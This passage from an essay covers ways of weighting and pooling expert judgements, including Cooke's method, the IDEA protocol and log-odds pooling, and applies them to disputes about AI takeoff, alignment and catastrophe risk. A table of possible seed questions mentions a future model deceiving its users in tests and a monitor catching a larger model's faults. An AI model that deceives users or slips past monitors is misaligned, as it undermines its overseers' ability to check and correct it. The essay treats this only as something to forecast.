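Cooke found that one kind of agreement, how often experts' ranges contained or missed the same true answers, was informative once he took the panel's overall accuracy into account. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the more accurate ones in accurate panels and the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels. Cooke admits that this is hardly surprising, since experts who agree with a mostly wrong panel will tend to be wrong too.

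The result still helps in judging a credentialed minority. Someone who knows only that most AI researchers disagree with a dissenter can't tell which kind of panel this is. The researchers' answers to seed questions could show whether agreeing with them is a good sign.

### Equal weights after discussion

Organisers often lack good seed questions or the time for them. The IDEA protocol ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate"), which ecologists use widely, improves experts' answers before combining them, usually with equal weights. Experts study a question and answer it privately, see one another's answers and discuss them, and then answer privately again. For each quantity they give a lowest plausible value, a highest one, a best estimate and their confidence that the range contains the truth. People tend to be less overconfident when asked for their confidence last than when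 asked for a range that should be right 90% of the time.

*Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, returns to an earlier trial in which 58 experts in eight groups answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find. The groups' average answers were often more accurate and better calibrated than those of the middle-ranked individual, and discussion improved the answers. Some individuals beat their group's average, but nobody could have identified them from their credentials. After applying Cooke's weights to the same experts, Hemming and colleagues concluded that these weights can improve on equal weights but are not guaranteed to.

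Discussion could help with AI questions because many respondents seem to interpret them differently. AI Impacts got dates about seventy years apart when it asked about machine intelligence in two ways, and a group that discussed the questions might have noticed why. Discussion is less likely to resolve deeper disagreement about the risk from AI, since four months of it in the 2022 tournament barely changed anyone's estimate.

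Equal weighting also makes the result depend on whom the organisers invite. If eight members of a panel put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and two put it at 50%, the average is 11.6%. If the organisers invite five of each, the average is 26%. A minority has as much influence as its share of the seats, which the organisers have to decide before anyone answers a question.

### Small groups with good records

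Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a compromise between trusting one expert and averaging everyone. Their "select crowd" method ranks people by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent judgements, and averages the top few. In simulations and 90 existing datasets, they found that averaging the best five was very accurate under a wide range of conditions. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, recommends the method for some settings.

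Five people are often enough because experts' errors are correlated. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 100 equally good experts has 31% of one expert's error variance, and the average of five has 44%. The average of five better experts will therefore be more accurate than the average of the hundred if their individual error variance is at least 30% lower. This assumes that the five experts' errors are no more correlated than everyone else's, which may not hold if they all trained together or rely on the same theory.

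Elicitation methods have to rank experts before the answers are known. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* studied millions of fantasy soccer players, who pick real footballers and score points when those footballers play well. It found that past performance could identify small groups that went on to beat the larger crowd. Few fields have so much data. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), identifying elite forecasters takes thousands of people and hundreds of questions over several years.

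In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, David Budescu and Eva Chen weighted forecasters by how much each one improved the crowd's forecast. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, these weights worked better than weights based on individual accuracy.

This could favour a dissenter. Suppose four people give an event an 80% chance and a fifth gives it 30%, lowering the average from 80% to 70%. The dissenter improves the group's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.49 if the event doesn't happen, and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.09 if it does. Over many similar questions, the dissenter helps the group as long as the event fails to happen more than a quarter of the time. Someone who is usually on the wrong side of 50% can therefore still deserve a place in the group. The same calculation would also identify a dissenter who makes the average worse.

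### The surprisingly popular answer

The weights described so far all depend on past performance. In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method that can favour an informed minority without a record of its accuracy. Organisers ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

One of the researchers' examples was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, even if most people say yes.

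The mathematics is simple for a question with two answers. Suppose that 35% of people would say no if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 10% would say no if it were. Someone who knows these figures and gives a probability q that Philadelphia is not the capital should predict that the share saying no will be

35% × q + 10% × (1 − q)

Anyone who isn't certain that Philadelphia is not the capital of Pennsylvania will predict that less than 35% of people give the correct answer. The actual share is 35%, because Philadelphia is not the capital, so the correct answer is more common than people predict on average. The argument works for any such question if people would give an answer more often when it is true than when it is false, and if they understand how often others would give it in each case.

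Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged to be harmless or cancerous, and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

The method fails when people misjudge one another for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose 4% of a population believes the moon landings were faked, but people predict on average that only 2% do. "Faked" is then surprisingly popular, although the people who choose it know less than everyone else. The method also can't find knowledge that nobody has. If researchers' opinions about takeoff would be the same whether or not a fast takeoff was coming, any gap between votes and predictions measures only how well they know their colleagues' opinions.

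Some participants in both the AI Impacts survey and the 2022 tournament seem to have misjudged their colleagues' views. Such errors could easily decide which answer counts as surprisingly popular. Suppose 30% of researchers expect a fast takeoff and predict that 50% of their colleagues do, while the rest expect a gradual takeoff and predict 20%. The average prediction is 29%, just below the actual 30%, so a fast takeoff is surprisingly popular. If the first group predicted 55% instead, the average would be 30.5%, and a gradual takeoff would be surprisingly popular.

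People who understand the method could also manipulate it by understating how much support they expect for their own side. And it picks an answer without giving a probability, so it can't be used to judge whether the risk of catastrophe is nearer 2% or 20%. A surprisingly popular minority view on takeoff or alignment would be a reason to ask what the minority knows, but not a good enough reason to adopt that view. The 2022 tournament collected both kinds of answer about long-run risks, but the simplest form of the method requires asking people to choose between two clear outcomes.

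### Seed questions for takeoff and alignment

Performance weights for the AI disputes would need seed questions that test the same kind of judgement. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about future results in the same field. Failing that, organisers can use unpublished past results in the field, or future results in a neighbouring one. Past results in a neighbouring field are a last resort.

Organisers sometimes have to draw seed questions from neighbouring fields. In one study, experts estimated the effects of a parasite on an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. There were no data on that combination, so the seed questions covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Organisers could use similar substitutes for questions about takeoff and alignment.

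| Dispute | Possible seed question | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | How many times faster than in 2024–25 will METR's next assessment find that Anthropic is improving its models? | Future result, same field |
| Takeoff | In an unpublished trial, how much less time did researchers with AI help need to finish a project? | Past result, same field |
| Takeoff | How much did output per engineer rise in the five years after chip designers automated a major step? | Past result, neighbouring field |
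| Alignment | In what percentage of tests will the next model deceive its users after the training that worked on the last one? | Future result, same field |
| Alignment | What percentage of a larger model's faults did a monitor built for a smaller one catch? | Past result, same field |

Experts must not already know the answers to the seed questions, so laboratory staff couldn't be tested on their own company's unpublished results. The seed questions should also require judgement instead of memory, and they should have the same format as the question that matters. Matching the format is easier for takeoff than for alignment. Experts can give a range for the number of months between two levels of AI ability, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a yes-or-no question. The usual version of Cooke's model works only for quantities, and the version for yes-or-no questions needs many more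 seed questions.

Most studies have used about ten calibration questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a typical workshop. Cooke calculates that an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time will still get a higher accuracy score than a perfectly calibrated expert 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. He suggests about 20 questions for telling severe overconfidence from good calibration. Even 50 aren't enough to distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time.

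These figures assume that the questions are independent, but many results in AI depend on the same trend. If the errors on 20 questions have a correlation of 0.3, the questions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. Cooke's formula would treat them as 20 independent questions, so it could reduce an expert's weight to almost nothing for a single mistake about the pace of progress. If organisers had used benchmark scores from 2022 to 2025 as seed questions, most experts' ranges might have been too low repeatedly. Nearly all the weight could then have gone to a few people who expected fast progress, whether they had good reasons or made one lucky guess.

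Hanea and Nane similarly warn that when every expert is badly calibrated, the model may give all the weight to the least bad one. They think equal weights are much better in that case. An AI panel would therefore need some questions whose answers fast progress would raise, some whose answers it would lower, and some whose answers it would barely affect.

The 2022 tournament partly tested whether such weights would matter. It had 38 scored questions, more than Cooke's panels usually answer, and accuracy on them had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Giving the accurate participants more weight would therefore probably have changed the group's estimate of AI risk very little. But only some of the questions concerned AI, and none tested whether a method for controlling one model would work on its successor.

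## How far should a non-expert's probability move?

A non-expert can start from their own probability and treat each expert's opinion as evidence, or pool the experts' probabilities into one and adopt the result. Both methods require judgements that can't be calculated, such as how much the experts have influenced one another. The non-expert can still calculate how much each judgement affects the final probability.

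### Treating opinions as evidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert then endorses it, and the reader thinks the endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 33%. Five such endorsements from independent experts would multiply the original odds by 32 and raise the probability to 89%.

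If any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five are equivalent to 1.67 independent experts under the formula for the effective number. The likelihood ratio is then 2^1.67, or about 3.2, which gives a probability of only 44%.

The exponent is an approximation because the formula describes averages of numerical estimates, not endorsements. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) suggest a similar shortcut in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. If five people's opinions are worth those of three independent people, each opinion gets an exponent of three fifths. The paper leaves open whether any simple formula can handle correlation properly.

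The calculation must also include the majority's testimony. Suppose twenty other experts reject the claim, and each rejection is twice as likely if the claim is false. With the same correlation, the twenty count as 1.9 independent experts and divide the odds by 3.7. The reader ends at 17%, slightly below the initial 20%. Someone who hears only the five, perhaps in a documentary, will stop at 44%. But if the reader's 20% came from a survey of the field, it already includes the majority's view, and counting the twenty again would be a mistake.

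### When experts give numbers

Many experts give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the same number can be strong evidence from one person and no evidence from another. Easwaran and colleagues use the example of a basketball fan who always overrates the home team. If the fan would say 60% before an average game, hearing "60%" tells a listener nothing. Where b is this break-even point and q is the probability the expert gives, the likelihood ratio is

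q(1 − b) ÷ ((1 − q)b)

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%. The likelihood ratio is 19 if the reader expected this person to say 5%, 4 if the reader expected 20%, and 1 if the researcher belongs to a circle where 50% is the normal answer.

A change of mind can be more informative than a settled view. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, point out that people often describe how their opinion shifted when they can't easily explain the evidence behind it. A researcher who moves from 10% to 50% has in effect reported evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The reader can use that figure if the researcher responded sensibly to evidence the reader hasn't already counted.

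The experts' starting points also affect how to combine their probabilities. An essay titled *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who gather separate evidence and both arrive at 25%. If both began at 50%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim, and together their evidence brings the probability down to 10%. If both began at 10%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the combined probability is 50%. The average would be 25% in either case.

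Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a further problem with splitting the difference. Suppose a reader would adopt either expert's probability after hearing only that expert, and would settle on a number in between if the two disagreed. A mathematical result shows that this policy is consistent only if the reader is certain that the experts will never disagree. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that multiplying the experts' odds avoids the problem, as long as the reader divides out the experts' shared starting point so that it counts only once.

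But multiplying requires the experts to have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which two people each reach a probability of two thirds after a coin toss. If they saw the same toss, the answer is still two thirds, but if they saw different tosses, it is three quarters. Most AI researchers have read the same papers and seen the same test results, so some form of average is usually safer. Laboratory staff who have seen unreleased results are an exception.

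### Three ways to pool

Suppose 70% of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the other 30% put it at 50%. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. This is the same as multiplying the odds after raising each to the power of its weight. The majority's odds are 1 to 19 and the minority's are even, so the pooled odds are

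(1 ÷ 19)^0.7 × 1^0.3 = 0.127

which is a probability of 11.3%. The median is 5%, because more than half of the experts gave that answer. The table shows what happens if the reader gives each member of the minority extra weight.

| Weight of each minority member | Average of probabilities | Log-odds pooling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the majority's | 18.5% | 11.3% | 5% |
| Double | 25.8% | 17.0% | 5% |
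| Triple | 30.3% | 21.6% | 50% |

The choice of rule can matter as much as the weights. Switching from log-odds pooling to a plain average raises the answer by about seven points, and so does doubling the minority's weight within a plain average. The median stays at 5% until each minority member has 2.33 times the weight of each majority member, then jumps to 50%. Below that threshold, it would stay at 5% even if the minority said 99%.

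Correlation also affects the weights. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5 within each camp, the majority counts as 1.97 experts and the minority as 1.94. Averaging the probabilities with those weights gives 27%. The same 100 opinions can therefore produce a probability anywhere from 5% to 27%, before the reader gives any expert extra weight for a prize or a good record.

### Choosing a pooling rule

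Log-odds pooling has a good record on questions with known answers. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) says it performs very well on real data, citing work such as *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. The median has also done well, generally beating the average in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments. When forecasts are close together, the choice of method hardly matters. For sets of ten forecasts, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.1140 for the average and 0.1138 for the median.

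In ordinary tournaments, an outlying forecast may be a careless mistake, in which case a rule that ignores it will do better. But when 30% of a field gives a much higher answer than the rest, carelessness is a poor explanation. These tournament results are therefore weak evidence about how to pool opinions on takeoff or alignment.

Log-odds pooling also gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after the experts' views are combined. If a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of catastrophe, log-odds pooling gives 20% in either order. A plain average gives 27% if the experts update first and 31% if the reader pools first. This difference is a weaker objection to averaging than it seems, because the minority gave the finding a higher chance in advance and should gain some weight for being right. If the reader adjusts the weights accordingly, the average is 31%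 in either order.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging probabilities is right when one expert has a sound model and the reader can't tell which one. If the majority has a 70% chance of having the sound model and the minority has 30%, the answer has to be 18.5%. The essay adds that log-odds pooling can break the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of three outcomes must happen, three experts might each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Log-odds pooling then gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. A commenter replied that the reader could scale the results up to 100%, but then the answer for one outcome would depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

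The log-odds method also has a practical problem with real surveys, because a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, whatever everyone else thinks. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction in 2023, and that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) had the same problem with that survey's questions about dates.

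Replacing zeros with a small number avoids the problem, but Adamczewski found that the choice of number greatly affects the result. Suppose ten of the hundred experts in the earlier example had said 0% instead of 5%. The average would fall only from 18.5% to 18%. Log-odds pooling would give 9.7% if the reader replaced each zero with 1%, but 4.1% if the reader used one in a million.

For takeoff and alignment, averaging the probabilities seems the best default. The two sides have different models of how AI will develop, so one may be roughly right and the other badly wrong. Averaging also keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result. Its main weakness is that it weights each camp by its share of experts, which isn't the chance that the camp is right. A reader should therefore try several weights and report the range.

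### Prize-winners who expect a fast takeoff

In this hypothetical case, six prize-winning AI researchers, none of whom has made scored forecasts, say that AI will go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year. The reader gives the claim a 20% chance after studying surveys of the field. That figure already accounts for how many researchers agree with the six, so the reader learns only that some of those who agree are eminent.

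Workshops run by Burgman and colleagues suggest a correlation of about 0.18 between status and accuracy. If that holds for AI, someone two standard deviations above average in status would be more accurate than a randomly chosen colleague about 60% of the time. If we treat that 60% as the chance that the prize-winner is right when the two disagree, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). This ratio is generous, because a small advantage over several questions means an even smaller one on any single question. DellaVigna and Pope found no advantage for full professors or highly cited academics, so a ratio of 1 is also possible.

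| Ratio for each prize-winner | Correlation of their errors | Combined ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 11.4 | 74% |

A combined ratio between 1 and 1.6 fits the evidence best, which puts the reader's probability between 20% and 29%. All six probably rely on the same argument about recursive self-improvement, so a high correlation is realistic.

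How far a reader should move depends most on whether the experts reached their conclusion independently. If each had reached it from separate experiments, even a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would justify a large move. A reader should therefore find out how each expert came to expect a fast takeoff before considering their prizes. The reader's starting probability also matters a great deal. With a combined ratio of 1.6, a reader who starts at 5% ends at 8%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 62%.

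Prize-winners who dismiss a fast takeoff should be given the same weight. If the six had said it wouldn't happen, a ratio of 1.6 against the claim would lower the reader's probability from 20% to 13%.

### Accurate forecasters who doubt alignment

In the second hypothetical case, four little-known people have each made about a hundred scored forecasts of AI progress. They did well when progress was faster than expected and when it was slower, so their success doesn't come from one lucky guess about the trend. They now say that very capable AI will arrive by 2035 and that nobody will be able to align it. The reader thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment will fail.

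The group's record is most relevant to its forecast of when very capable AI will arrive. Suppose the reader thinks alignment has a 30% chance of failing if such AI arrives by 2035, because there will be less time to prepare, and a 10% chance if it arrives later. The reader considers the two arrival times equally likely, which gives their original estimate of 20%. If people with such records are right on three quarters of evenly balanced questions, a likelihood ratio of 3 would be reasonable for the group's forecast of an early arrival. The chance of an early arrival then rises from 50% to 75%, which raises the chance that alignment fails from 20% to 25% without relying on the group's judgement about alignment.

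Any further movement depends on how much of their skill carries over from AI progress to alignment. The table raises the ratio of 3 to the power of that share.

| Share of skill that carries over | Ratio for their view on alignment | Probability that alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% |
| A tenth | 1.1 | 27% |
| A quarter | 1.3 | 30% |
| Half | 1.7 | 37% |
| All | 3 | 50% |

Nobody has measured this share, and short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament barely correlated with estimates of long-run risk. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.3 is therefore reasonable for the minority's view on alignment, which would move a reader who starts at 25% to somewhere between 25% and 30%.

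This answer depends most on carry-over, and better evidence of it could justify a much larger move. One example would be a record of the four correctly predicting which alignment methods would still work on the next generation of models.

If the same four people expected AI by 2035 but thought alignment would be easy, a ratio of 1.3 would again put the reader at about 20%. Their early date would raise the reader's estimate of the risk, and their confidence in alignment would lower it by about as much.

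Easwaran and colleagues show that giving a proven forecaster an exponent greater than 1 can make the reader more confident than the forecaster. For example, a reader who starts at 50% and gives an exponent of 2 to a forecaster who says 80% ends at 94%. This makes sense only if the reader thinks the forecaster is too cautious about their own evidence.

### Arguments the reader has already counted

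A reader who finds the minority's arguments convincing can easily count them twice. Suppose the arguments raise the reader's probability from 10% to 20%. The reader then notes that the people who made them are distinguished, applies a likelihood ratio of 2 and reaches 33%. But those people believe the claim because of the same arguments. Their belief is still some additional evidence, because it shows that people with technical knowledge found no fault in steps the reader couldn't check. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 for that evidence would raise the 20% to 23%.

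Evidence from one public event is consistent with people changing their estimates less when they already know the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at Harvard before and after Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered objections. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average probability given to extinction or a similar disaster if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

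| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 points |

A rise from 50% to 62% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A newcomer who has moved that far because of the talk shouldn't move much further because the speaker runs a research institute. The survey can't show whether the newcomers were right to move. The groups were small, the audience had chosen to attend, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

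Double counting can also occur when experts base their opinions on the same public facts. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. If each says there is an 80% chance of sun, nobody has learned anything. Multiplying their odds would give 98%, because it would count the local climate three times.

Chatbots add a new way to count the same evidence twice. Kauk put the extinction question from AI Impacts' survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. In their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. A reader who has seen the survey and then asks five chatbots is probably getting much of the same evidence again.

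### Extreme probabilities

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the probability of AI doom. LeCun's is less than 0.01%, Yudkowsky's is more than 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9%. The list comes from secondary sources, and people mean different things by "doom", so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

A reader who starts at 20% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76 to reach 95%, or about 2,500 in the other direction to reach 0.01%. One person's opinion can't provide evidence that strong, especially when that person has been just as confident for years.

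Extreme estimates also leave little room for a mistake in the argument behind them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that any expert's argument about AI risk has a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 10% if it did. An estimate of 0.01% then becomes 2%, and 95% becomes 78%. This multiplies the low estimate by 200 but lowers the high one by less than a fifth. Anyone defending a tiny probability therefore has to show that serious flaws are very unlikely, but a fair chance of error is compatible with a high one.

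This allowance also makes the pooling rule matter less. Averaging 0.01% and 95% gives 47.5%, while pooling their log-odds gives 4.2%. After the allowance, the two rules give 40% and 21%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk, because two experts from opposite ends of the dispute don't represent the field.

### Belief and action

A reader can support precautions against an AI catastrophe without thinking that one is likely. In simple terms, a precaution is worthwhile if

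probability of the catastrophe × share of the risk that the precaution removes × loss > cost

Suppose the loss would be 100 units and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk.

| Cost of the precaution | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 0.02 units | 0.2% |
| 0.3 units | 3% |
| 1.5 units | 15% |
| 3 units | 30% |

The cheapest precaution is worthwhile even at the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The 0.3-unit precaution is worthwhile under all three pooling rules in the 70–30 example, so the reader doesn't need to choose a rule. The choice matters for the 1.5-unit precaution, which is worthwhile at the average of 18.5% but not at the log-odds result of 11.3%. The most expensive precaution is worthwhile only if the reader gives each member of the minority about three times the usual weight.

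Averaging probabilities suits this kind of decision. If each camp has some chance of being right, the expected loss is the average of the two camps' predicted losses, weighted by those chances. Averaging the camps' probabilities with the same weights gives the same expected loss, but log-odds pooling usually doesn't.

The Harvard audience separated the two questions in this way. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% held both views.

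Precautions can do harm that is easy to miss in this formula. Delaying AI could postpone medical treatments, and rules strict enough to stop companies could give governments powers that they later misuse. A precaution might increase the risk if it moves the work to less careful developers. South Africa's delay in treating HIV shows that acting on a dissenter's view can be deadly when it means withholding something useful.

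Experts' risk estimates alone can't settle what to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports its case for halting the race to build superintelligence with Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10% to 25%. These figures are a good reason to look for precautions, but a halt is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to work and its drawbacks are small enough. Amodei, despite his estimate, still runs a company that builds some of the most capable systems.

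In July 2026, laboratory employees requested tools for pacing AI research. Developing them would have far smaller downsides than a halt, so it could be worthwhile at a much lower probability of catastrophe.
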